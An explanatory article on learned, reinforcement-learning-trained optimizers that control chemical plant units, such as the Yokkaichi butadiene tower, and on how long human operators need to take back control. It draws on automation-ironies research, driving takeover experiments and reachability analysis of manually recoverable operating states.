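# Taking over a plant from a learned optimizer

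## What learned optimizers do in plants and why takeover is hard

A learned optimizer is a controller trained on data or a simulator, by reinforcement learning or as a neural network, to choose valve positions or setpoints (the target values that simpler controllers hold). Conventional controllers use explicit models and tuning that engineers worked out. One learned optimizer has run part of a chemical plant in Japan since 2022, and companies in Japan and Saudi Arabia have since put AI controllers on a crude-oil unit and a gas-treating unit. Operators still supervise these units and have to take over if the optimizer fails or the plant moves into conditions that its training did not cover. Taking over can be harder than manual operation was before the optimizer was installed.

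### The layers of plant control

At the bottom of any process plant are instruments that measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and valves that change them. Most valves belong to a control loop, a small calculation that runs about once a second, compares one measurement with its setpoint and moves one valve to close the gap. The standard calculation is PID, for proportional-integral-derivative:

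valve signal = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that has persisted, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. A large unit can have hundreds of loops. The distributed control system (DCS), which consists of the plant's basic control computers and operator screens, runs them all. An operator can use the screens to switch a loop to manual and set the valve opening directly.

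A PID loop handles one variable at a time, which is awkward in equipment such as a distillation column, where more steam at the bottom changes the purity, pressure and liquid level together. Model predictive control (MPC) handles these interactions by using an explicit model to predict how the plant will respond over the coming minutes or hours. It finds the set of moves that gives the best result within stated limits, makes the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh readings. MPC is the usual form of advanced process control (APC). According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, APC gives setpoints to the PID loops in real time. So if the MPC fails, the PID loops keep holding the last setpoints they received.

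Safety functions are separate from the optimizer and the controllers. Interlocks block an action, such as a startup, until certain conditions hold. Emergency shutdown systems close valves and cut off feed when a measurement passes a trip point, whatever the controllers are doing. A trip protects people and equipment, but a takeover that ends in one is still an expensive failure, because the trip stops production and restarting a large unit can take days.

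Yokogawa's learned optimizer can set valve positions directly, enter setpoints for existing PID loops, or only suggest setpoints to an operator. If there are PID loops beneath the optimizer, they keep the plant under automatic control at the last setpoints after the optimizer stops. But stopping an optimizer that sets the valves directly leaves those valves without automatic control, unless engineers have kept a conventional controller ready.

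### How training produces a policy, and where the policy stops being reliable

What comes out of training is a policy, a rule that turns plant readings into control moves. In reinforcement learning the policy develops by trial and error, nearly always on a simulator, because nobody wants random experiments on a working column. At each step of simulated time the policy takes the readings and chooses a move, the simulator computes what the plant would do next, and a reward function converts the result into a score. A level close to target might add to the score, while steam use or impure product subtracts from it. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that its moves earn more, over many simulated runs. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

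r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the score at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later scores count for less. Engineers write the scoring rule and leave the choice of moves to the algorithm. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, called the design of the reward function the key to the method. The institute and Yokogawa developed the algorithm behind several of the deployments below, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018.

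The simulator can be built from design information and physical equations, or from data. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a data-driven Yokogawa workflow in which deep learning builds a simulator from two years of process history, reinforcement learning trains the policy on it, and engineers then install the policy at the site.

A simulator fitted to two years of operation should be fairly accurate about the states the plant visited in that time. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and nobody can tell how large its errors are because there is no data to check them against. Training can make this worse because the algorithm searches for high scores. If the simulator wrongly predicts cheap, steady running in some unvisited region, the policy will tend to steer the plant there. A simulator built on physical equations loses accuracy more gradually, since mass and energy balances hold everywhere,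 but engineers still estimate quantities such as heat loss and fouling from the conditions they happened to measure. Once in service, a policy returns a valve position for any readings. Unless engineers add a separate check, nothing in the output distinguishes a familiar state from one far outside the training data.

Yokogawa, the vendor, also qualifies its claim about situations not previously encountered, limiting it to "a certain extent" in the definition of autonomous control AI that it repeats in its announcements. It warns in a product note on its AI control service that learning does not guarantee the best control model and that performance depends on the equipment and the quality of the data.

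Plant history records what operators did, so a state missing from the data is usually one the operators have never run either. The policy is therefore least trustworthy in the states where the operators who would take over have the least experience.

### Why the most profitable operating point usually lies on a limit

An operating point is the set of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at which a unit is being held. Within the normal range, profit tends to change almost in proportion to what the operator adjusts. Each extra tonne of feed brings in roughly the same margin, and each extra tonne of steam costs the same. Profit therefore has no peak in the middle of the range and keeps rising until the plant reaches a constraint, a limit it must not cross for safety, quality or equipment reasons. Examples are a column that floods, a compressor at full speed or a vessel at its rated temperature.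 In the purely linear case, if an optimum exists, there is one at a corner of the allowed region, where several constraints bind at once.

Product quality works the same way. If customers pay for 99.5% purity and nothing extra for 99.8%, the plant earns nothing for the additional steam, so the cheapest acceptable operation is exactly at the specification. The optimum is usually at a constraint, but not always. For example, it can lie away from any constraint in reactors where a higher temperature speeds up both the main reaction and the unwanted side reactions.

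No plant can run exactly on a constraint, because its variables fluctuate. Operators leave a distance between the operating point and the constraint, called a back-off, and steadier control lets them shrink it. Yokogawa makes this point about APC, saying that smaller deviations let a plant run closer to its performance limits.

Suppose a column variable has a limit of 100. Under manual control it wanders by up to 5 on either side of its average, so operators hold the average at 95. A learned optimizer cuts the wandering to 2 and holds the average at 98, which is worth money every hour. Now the optimizer stops, and an operator takes over and controls the column as well as operators did before. The variable again wanders by up to 5, but around 98, so it can reach 103. To stay within the limit, the operator has to bring the average back down to 95 before the next large swing. The operator also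 has less time to react, because at any given rate of drift the variable covers a distance of 2 in two-fifths of the time it takes to cover 5.

### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned optimizer in a working plant runs a distillation tower at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation when the project began in August 2020, and has belonged to ENEOS Materials since April 2022. The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with close boiling points. The liquid level in the tower is hard to control, and quality suffers when it fluctuates. The plant heats the tower partly with waste heat, and the best way to use that heat changes with the weather. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes operators adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep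 the level steady while capturing as much waste heat as they could. The plant had tried and failed to automate those valves with its distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control (APC).

ENEOS Materials chose the tower for that reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well.

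The team built a dynamic simulator of the plant and trained an FKDPP policy on it. Engineers then tested the policy on live data and on past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they could not explain a behavior, or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained the policy. For the next six months, the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the valve settings into the DCS.

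The policy ran in closed loop, moving the valves itself, for 35 days from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. Rule-based limits restricted what the policy could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the optimizer off and return to conventional DCS operation. Under conventional operation, a person had adjusted these two valves every 15 minutes, so switching the optimizer off appears to have meant returning to manual work.

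Over the following year the optimizer coped with a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and daily changes in feed composition, and used about 40% less steam than manual control had. It has been in routine service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problems that Sakura attributed to the model. This is good evidence that a policy can keep working through ordinary variation in weather and feed. The record is less clear on changes to the plant itself. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model had remained usable after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, whereas Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later account based on interviews, describes a new and more stable version starting up after the shutdown in April 2022. The two may refer to different shutdowns.

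Operators never took over during the 35 days, but a member of the production team recalled in an interview that they phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous, he said, because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. A colleague described valve operations "that humans would never think of" and noted that the optimizer can work both valves at once, which a person cannot do. The operators have since grown comfortable with it, and some say they learn from watching it.

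### Other plants

The oil company ENEOS runs a separate project with the AI firm Preferred Networks at its Kawasaki refinery. According to ENEOS (2024), since January 2024 an AI system has continuously operated the atmospheric distillation unit there, which does the first major separation of crude oil. The system monitors 24 key operating factors on a unit with 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves simultaneously, including during the disturbance caused by switching crudes. A second AI system runs a butadiene extraction unit at the refinery. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular use and as more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation, but gives no savings figure for either.

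Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several coordinated FKDPP agents to control acid gas removal. In this process, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from raw gas, and steam then regenerates the solution. The agents trained on a simulator, and Yokogawa introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, around 5% less power use and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". A detailed evaluation was still under way.

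Vendors have begun to build support for learned optimizers into the control system itself. On November 19, 2026, Yokogawa began selling a new release of its DCS, CENTUM, with AI functions as standard. Yokogawa describes the release as supporting "AI control" and including "AI estimation" (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). A plant that buys it no longer needs a special project to connect a learned optimizer to its basic controls.

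Honeywell, a competitor, is aiming at a different part of the operator's job, the abnormal situations that earlier automation left to people. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reported in January that the petrochemical producer Borouge, after trials in 2025, had completed a proof of concept for AI-powered operations at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes AI agents that manage abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, so that less experienced people can run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Honeywell and Borouge spoke of potential gains in efficiency and reliability. The agents may well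 not be learned optimizers in the sense used here.

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that sell the systems or the ones that bought them, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The steam savings are easy to measure and probably about right, but a 40% saving over manual control on a tower that nobody had managed to automate does not carry over to a unit already under good MPC. In the four years since the Yokkaichi trial, neither company has published how often operators switched the optimizer off, why, what state the tower was in or how long it took to settle. The claim "without model-related problems" would still be true if operators had taken over a dozen times because of failed sensors or upsets elsewhere in the plant. Aramco's fall in manual intervention was also reported without a count.

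### Why the operator gets the plant at the worst moment

The reasons to care about those missing numbers go back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which argued that automating a process can enlarge the human operator's problems instead of removing them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants. Her starting point was that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly coping with abnormal conditions.

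Manual skill fades without use. Studies of process operators have shown that an experienced operator moves a variable to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent a few years watching an automatic system may therefore make the plant oscillate as a novice would when he takes over. He then cannot easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or his own misjudged correction, and the extra corrections add to his workload. Something is probably already wrong with the process if he has been called on, so he needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

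Knowledge has the same problem, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have them. Yokkaichi is now reaching that point. Its operators in 2022 had worked the two valves by hand for years, but someone who joined afterwards may never have had to. Even the six months of typing in the policy's advice were of limited use as training if Bainbridge is right that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who choose the actions themselves, and get no practice at deciding what to do.

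Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing at the moment, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to act at once must do so without it. Watching the screens doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Experiments would be needed to find out how many seconds or minutes an operator needs in practice. Bainbridge ran none for this paper, which bases its argument on other people's studies.

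It is also an argument about how hard each takeover is, and we can infer little from it about how many fail in total. If an optimizer made takeovers ten times rarer and each one three times as likely to fail, the plant would still see fewer failed takeovers. This is a fair point in the optimizer's favor, and it might well be true at Yokkaichi, but checking it requires knowing how much rarer takeovers became and how much more likely each was to fail. The companies have published neither number.

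### Close to a limit, unfamiliar, or unstable

Bainbridge wrote about automation in general. A learned optimizer changes the state the plant is in when the operator takes over, and different changes can require different remedies.

With the column held at 98 against a limit of 100, the operator has too little time to act. They know the column and which way to move, and have probably made that move hundreds of times. A larger back-off would help, as would an earlier warning or an automatic step that lowers the average before the operator touches anything.

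A unit may instead be far from every limit but in a state that nobody has run by hand, because the policy found a combination of valve positions no operator would have tried. If that state is stable, the operator can leave the valves alone and the plant will stay roughly where it is or drift slowly, which leaves time to think. But experience may mislead the operator about what to do next, since a valve that normally lowers the level might have little effect there, or might raise it. The nervous phone calls at Yokkaichi came from something like this, when operators saw valve moves they could not account for on a tower that was behaving well. Practice in such states helps operators know what to do, as does a policy that avoids needlessly strange states or a display that makes them understandable.

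Leaving the valves alone is exactly the wrong response in an unstable state. The textbook example is an exothermic reactor, a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat while a coolant carries it away. The heat released climbs steeply with temperature and then levels off as the reactant runs out, while the heat removed rises in a straight line, so the two curves can cross at three temperatures. At the coldest crossing almost nothing reacts. At the hottest, nearly everything does, but the temperature may ruin the product or the vessel. The middle one is often where a company would like to operate, and there the release curve is steeper than the removal line:

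d(heat released)/dT > d(heat removed)/dT

If the reactor becomes slightly too warm, it gains more heat than it loses and warms further. With the coolant fixed, a small deviation δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀·e^(t/τ), where τ is the growth time. A fast automatic loop can hold the reactor at this point indefinitely by continually adjusting the coolant. Whether a person could do the same depends on how τ compares with human delay, so recoverability needs to be tested properly.

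Where τ is a few seconds, neither more training nor a better display will help. For failures that develop that fast, Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and not building the process at all if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A learned optimizer should therefore hold a reactor at such an operating point only if another automatic controller can bring the reactor under control when the optimizer stops controlling it.

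## How long an operator needs to take over

When a column variable is drifting towards its limit, a takeover succeeds only if the operator's correction takes effect before the variable reaches the limit. Whoever decides how close to the limit the optimizer may run therefore needs to know the takeover time, from the first sign that a person is needed until that person's actions begin to correct the plant. This includes the time the operator takes to notice the sign and the time the plant takes to respond after the operator enters a new valve position. A distillation column can take minutes to respond to a change in steam.

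### The parts of takeover time

The operator has to notice the problem, work out what state the plant is in, choose a move and make it, and then wait for the process to respond. The table shows how long each step takes for the invented column with a limit of 100.

| Part | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 1 | An alarm sounds and the operator finds out which unit it concerns |
| Working out the plant's state | 4 | The operator checks which controller has stopped, whether the readings are believable and where the valves and neighboring variables stand |
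| Deciding and acting | 1 | The operator picks a correction and enters it |
| Waiting for the process | 2 | The correction works its way through the column until the variable stops rising |
| **Total** | **8** | |

These times are round numbers chosen for illustration. They are plausible for a slow distillation column but much too long for a compressor. Each part would vary between operators and from night to night, so plant staff have to measure the times on their own unit and design for the slow ones.

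If the optimizer holds the variable at 98, an operator who needs eight minutes to take over can save the column only if the variable drifts by less than 0.25 a minute. At the old average of 95, the operator could cope with a drift of about 0.6 a minute.

An operator will quickly notice a failure if the optimizer stops outright and sets off an alarm, but may take far longer than a minute if it keeps running and controls the plant badly. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and also recommended using audible alarms to alert operators to rare faults.

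Working out the plant's state takes longest in this budget because the operator has not been controlling the column and starts with little information. Deciding and acting can be quick if the right move is familiar, and Bainbridge suggested that operators could "buy time" in moderately fast failures with responses they have practiced until they are automatic. If a failure requires more separate actions than a person can make in the time available, she would have automation make some of them. The operator must then wait for the process to respond, and skill cannot shorten the first part of that wait, called dead time, during which the measured variable does not react to the move at all.

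### What the driving experiments measured

Most takeover experiments have put people in cars, usually simulated ones. The driver reads, plays a game or watches the road while the car drives itself. Then a warning sounds or an obstacle appears, and the experimenters time the response.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the warning or event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the averages was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from drivers who were given a 60-second countdown.

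The team studied what lengthens a takeover by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looking for correlations across experiments, and fitting a statistical model that combined the two. The three methods mostly agreed. In the paired comparisons, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover on average. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. A warning by sound or vibration shortened takeovers by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual one, although few studies had tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

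Drivers take over faster when the situation is more urgent, which complicates the use of any of these numbers. They took 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, also found that drivers took longer when they had more time. They took 1.14 seconds on average when experimenters allowed 3 seconds, and 3.04 when experimenters allowed 7. A slow takeover may therefore mean that the driver could not go faster, or that the driver had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues concluded that future research should separate drivers' ability from their motivation.

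Averages also hide the slowest responders, whom a designer has to worry about. Takeover times have a long tail, and the spread grows with the average (the correlation was 0.82). Earlier experiments had concentrated on emergencies, so in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, engineers at the University of Southampton, measured how long people take when nothing is wrong, for example before a planned motorway exit. They issued takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway driving. Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those with a second task were slower. Stanton told The Engineer (*UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*) that the challenge for designers was to accommodate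 the full range of response times, not only the mean or median.

A more recent experiment found much the same range. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports on 97 people who used simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each did eight drives, most of them while watching a film, playing Tetris, reading a magazine, doing a puzzle, drinking or pretending to eat popcorn. The researchers asked them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Average times were mostly between 3 and 5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. Even with no other activity, a few people took as long as 15 seconds.

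Takeover times have been shorter on real roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded. Those drivers were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so owners who have stopped paying attention would probably be slower.

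### From the first action to steady control

All of these times end when the driver first does something, but the Department for Transport's experiment gives several reasons to doubt that the driver is in control by then. At the London site, only 12% of participants put the handheld phone away completely before driving, and only 16% stopped the film. Hardly anyone checked the mirrors. About 17% in London and 10% at Loughborough did not reach the speed required by the road signs or surrounding traffic within the 30 seconds allowed, which suggests that they had not understood why the car had handed over. The times for reaching that speed differed greatly between the two sites, so the experiment does not give a usable figure for how long understanding takes.

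Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tracked second by second how 37 experienced drivers took over from automation in a motion-based simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes and gave the driver a minute of manual control. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. In both, drivers took about 10 seconds to really begin steering. They then made a burst of corrections, and their steering steadied only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers whose automation had switched off on schedule kept their lane position and gaze steadier than those whose automation had switched off because they looked away.

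So the Leeds drivers took more than ten times as long to reach steady control as the 2.72 seconds that drivers in the pooled studies typically needed for a first action. The comparison is loose, because the Leeds drivers faced no emergency at handover and could wait. The study also defined "steady" by when the curves flattened and did not compare these drivers with people who had been driving manually all along. But the order of events probably matters for plants too. In the first ten seconds the car held its lane particularly well, most likely because the drivers were barely steering and it was still on the course the automation had set. A column may look equally calm just after the optimizer stops, but that is little evidence that the operator has it under control.

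Carmakers can allow for the gap by adding spare time. Liang and colleagues write the time budget, meaning the time between the warning and the point where the automation can no longer cope, as

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to plan and complete the maneuver, and allows for errors in predicting how long the takeover will take. Subtracting measured takeover times from the budgets recommended in earlier studies gave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But the recommendations depend on which budgets the experimenters tried. One study, for example, tested 5 and 7 seconds and recommended at least 7. The 6-second figure is a rough guide at best, but it suggests the buffer should be longer than the takeover itself.

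Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers somewhat more time than they need to take over improves outcomes, but giving them far more makes outcomes worse, because they lose alertness or treat the early request as a false alarm. Control room operators would likewise soon learn to ignore a warning that regularly comes long before anything happens.

The eight-minute budget for the column has no buffer. It ends when the variable starts to turn, and the operator may still be overcorrecting then.

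### The ten-second rule on the road

Regulators have already had to set a number based on this research. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the international rule for cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. The first version came into force in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

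When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, which is a request that the driver take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. To reduce distraction, it also has to suspend any built-in display the driver was using for something else. If the driver has not taken over ten seconds after the demand, the car can begin a minimum risk maneuver to bring itself to a stop.

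Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in the experiments, but shorter than the slowest responses and far shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds the Leeds drivers needed to settle. Participants in the Department for Transport's experiment were not told about the ten-second limit, and some exceeded it. The study questions whether the period is long enough. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds.

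The automatic stop makes the rule workable despite this. If the driver is asleep or slow to respond, the car stops, which can be dangerous on a motorway but is much better than continuing uncontrolled. The stop does not help a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds without understanding the situation, because that counts as a successful takeover. A plant using the same rule would need an equivalent to the stop, such as a conventional controller that takes over if no operator responds. It would also need a better test of readiness than whether someone has touched the controls.

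### What carries over to a plant

The things that slow drivers probably slow operators too. An operator on the phone or filling in a work permit has to put that task aside first, like a driver holding a device. A value that changes color on one of a dozen screens is a weaker signal than a sound. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Operators should likewise take longer when several variables in a unit are moving at once. They should also benefit from having taken over before, which is an argument for regular practice.

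The takeover times measured in driving studies do not carry over to plants. A car begins to respond within a fraction of a second of the driver's moving the wheel, so those studies can ignore the wait for the process, which takes two of the eight minutes in the column. A driver controls only steering and speed, while an operator who resumes control of the Kawasaki crude unit has to think about 13 valves and know how they affect one another. Drivers can also see the road, whereas operators have to work out the state of the unit from numbers and trends on separate screens. Some information they would like, such as the composition of a product, may arrive only after a laboratory has analyzed a sample.

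The comparison is also too favorable to operators because the Leeds drivers were taking back a task they did by hand all the time. They all had more than ten years of experience and drove about 27,000 miles a year on average. An operator whose unit has run on a learned optimizer for four years is more like a driver who has hardly touched a steering wheel in that time, and none of these experiments tested such drivers.

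A slow process helps the operator in some ways. Bainbridge thought a manual shutdown was acceptable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. Many columns can be left that long, but a car on a motorway cannot. Even so, multiplying driving results by some factor for slowness would not give a takeover time for a plant, because only the last of the four parts depends directly on how fast the process is, and the second depends mostly on how much the operator has to find out.

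### Experiments on simulated plants

There is much less evidence from process control. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, and analyzed results from 87 of them. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the field was expected to have fixed the fault.

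In both tank scenarios, the experimenters measured reaction time, response time and recovery time from the start of the fault. Reaction time ended when the participant switched the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual, response time when they made the right adjustment (or changed over to the backup), and recovery time when the pressure alarm cleared. Measuring them separately is useful because each delay has a different remedy. A late switch to manual suggests a problem with alarms, while a long gap between the switch and the right adjustment suggests that the operator did not know what to do.

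The researchers split participants into four groups with increasing support. The first had none, the second had prioritized alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early and recommended recovery steps. In the tank scenarios, participants with AI support reacted and recovered significantly faster. In the alarm flood, AI support made no clear difference to how well people coped. The group with prioritized alarms made fewer errors there and kept the reactor running longer than the group without them, but set the cooling less accurately. If this holds for working operators, decision support would shorten takeovers that were already fairly easy, but operators would still need the four minutes to work out the plant's state in the hard ones.

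The experiment provides little evidence about operators who have gone a long time without controlling the plant. The fault came 60 seconds into each run, so nobody had time to lose track of what the process was doing, and nobody's skills had faded. The plant also had a written procedure for each fault.

Psychologists have studied the effect of losing automation more directly with AutoCAMS, a laboratory simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. Participants keep oxygen, pressure and other variables in range with the help of an automated aid that diagnoses faults and, in some versions, corrects them. The experimenters then take the aid away and compare these participants with others who worked by hand throughout. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, combined results from experiments on many kinds of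 automation. The more of a task the automation did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when the automation chose actions for people rather than only helping them interpret information.

A learned optimizer that moves valves is well past that point. One that only gives advice is arguably past it too, which fits Bainbridge's doubts about advisory mode as practice. The laboratory tasks last only hours, though, and the participants are usually students. These experiments probably capture the loss of awareness fairly well but hardly capture the slow loss of skill.

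Nuclear engineers avoid relying on a precise takeover time. When they analyze an accident, they assume that operators do nothing for a fixed period after it begins, and automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe until then. The period differs between countries and types of accident. Operators may act sooner, and often would, but the safety case cannot depend on it. Applied to a learned optimizer, this would mean that the unit has to stay within its limits for the whole period with nobody touching it. This test is stricter than asking whether a good operator could save the unit, and it is expensive for a column whose extra profit comes from running at 98, but it doesn't require an estimate of how quickly a surprised operator thinks.

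Companies that run learned optimizers have not published takeover times, so there is almost no evidence to base an estimate on. The four minutes for working out the plant's state are the part most likely to be wrong. An operator who finds the valves in positions no colleague would have chosen has to decide, with no procedure to follow, whether the positions are a fault or the reason the unit was running so well. But if the optimizer held the unit steady until it stopped controlling it, the operator may take over a more stable plant than a struggling PID loop would leave. For a slow column, the eight-minute estimate could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

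## Which operating points an operator can recover by hand

Suppose a fault in the column pushes the variable up by 0.4 a minute. If operators were running the column by hand at an average of 95, the variable would take 12.5 minutes to reach the limit of 100. If the optimizer were holding it at 98, it would take 5 minutes. An operator who needs eight minutes to take over would stop the rise at 98.2 in the first case and at 101.2 in the second, three minutes after the variable crossed the limit.

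With an eight-minute takeover, a state with value x and drift r per minute is recoverable if

x + 8r ≤ 100

At a drift of 0.4, the highest recoverable value is 96.8. The optimizer lets the variable move by 2 around its average, so the operator has enough time if a fault starts when the variable is at 96, but little more than a minute if it starts at 99.5. The 96.8 limit is slightly generous because the rule only requires the operator to stop the rise, and the operator still has to bring the average back to 95 afterwards.

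### The manually recoverable set

A manually recoverable state is one from which an operator, with human delay and a human number of moves, can bring the plant to a known safe state without crossing a constraint. The manually recoverable set contains all such states. To test whether a state belongs to it, engineers have to look for a sequence of moves that meets these conditions:

- No move takes effect until the takeover delay is over.
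- After that, moves come no faster than a person can make them and check the result, for example one every minute or two.
- Each move changes only one or two variables.
- The plant stays within every constraint throughout, including during the delay.
- The plant ends in a region where operators know from experience that they can hold it, such as the column at an average of 95.

The state includes valve positions and controller modes as well as temperatures and levels, because the plant's behavior during the delay before the operator acts depends on them. More states are recoverable if PID loops keep holding their last setpoints than if the valves freeze.

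The conditions require only that a suitable sequence of moves exists. A sequence is of little use if a tired operator wouldn't think of it, so a stricter test would accept only moves from a short list that operators have practiced. The set of recoverable points also depends on who is on shift and what has gone wrong, and it shrinks when one operator is looking after two units.

### How reachability analysis finds such states

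Control engineers already have a method for this kind of problem. Reachability analysis starts from the forbidden states and works backwards in time, finding every state from which the system ends up in a forbidden one whatever the controller does. The controller can keep the system safe from all the remaining states. For a system whose rate of change is f(x, u, d), where u is the controller's input and d is a disturbance, the calculation solves

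∂J/∂t + min[0, max over u of min over d of (∂J/∂x)·f(x, u, d)] = 0

J starts positive inside the constraints and negative outside. As the calculation runs backwards in time, it uses the control input that raises J most and the disturbance that lowers it most. The "min[0, …]" ensures that a state that becomes unsafe stays unsafe. States where J is still zero or above at the end are safe.

Matni and Oishi, in *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, adapted reachability analysis to systems that a person and an automatic controller move at the same time. They run the calculation under three assumptions about the person. Treating the person as a disturbance gives the "safe" states. Assuming the person does nothing gives the "marginally safe" states, which the automation can handle alone. Treating the person as a perfect helper gives the "recoverably safe" states. Each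 set contains the one before it, and the person has to act in the recoverably safe states that are not marginally safe.

In one example, an object on a line must stay within 5 units of the center. The automation brakes it with a force of 3, and the person can add a force of up to 3 in either direction. Suppose the object is at 4 and moving outward at speed 3, so it has 1 unit left to stop in. Stopping distance is speed squared over twice the total braking force, so with the automation alone the object needs 1.5 units and crosses the limit. With the person's full help it needs 0.75 units and stops in time. If the person instead pushes outward with a force of 2, it needs 4.5 units.

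This calculation includes no human delay. If the automation brakes alone until the person joins in after a delay θ, the object stops at 4.75 + 1.5θ − 0.75θ². That is beyond 5 once θ is more than about 0.18 time units, so a delay of 0.2 is enough to lose a state that the three-way classification calls recoverable. In an earlier paper, *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, Matni and Oishi wrote that the recoverable set assumes a pilot acting "as precisely as any automaton", so the manually recoverable set has to be smaller.

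That earlier paper applied the three sets to the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The crew had accidentally triggered an automatic go-around and pushed the nose down to continue landing, while the automation trimmed the tail to bring the nose up. In the paper's model, the aircraft was in a safe state while these inputs opposed each other. When the crew switched back to manual, the same state became only marginally safe, meaning the aircraft would stay within its limits if nobody touched the elevator control. The crew then tried to climb away by hand, which took the modeled aircraft through the recoverable region and into a stall.

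Switching off an optimizer could leave a plant unit's temperatures and flows unchanged but give operators fewer ways to keep it within its limits. A standard move that they have used for years may then be wrong.

### Checking whether the display lets the operator recover

The ability to recover a state is of little use if the operator cannot tell that it needs recovering. In *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues asked whether a cockpit display gives pilots enough information to land or abandon the landing safely. They computed the states from which each maneuver stays within the aircraft's limits, and the overlap where a pilot can still do either. They then reduced the aircraft's behavior to a small diagram of modes and the events that switch between them, and compared it with a similar diagram of the display.

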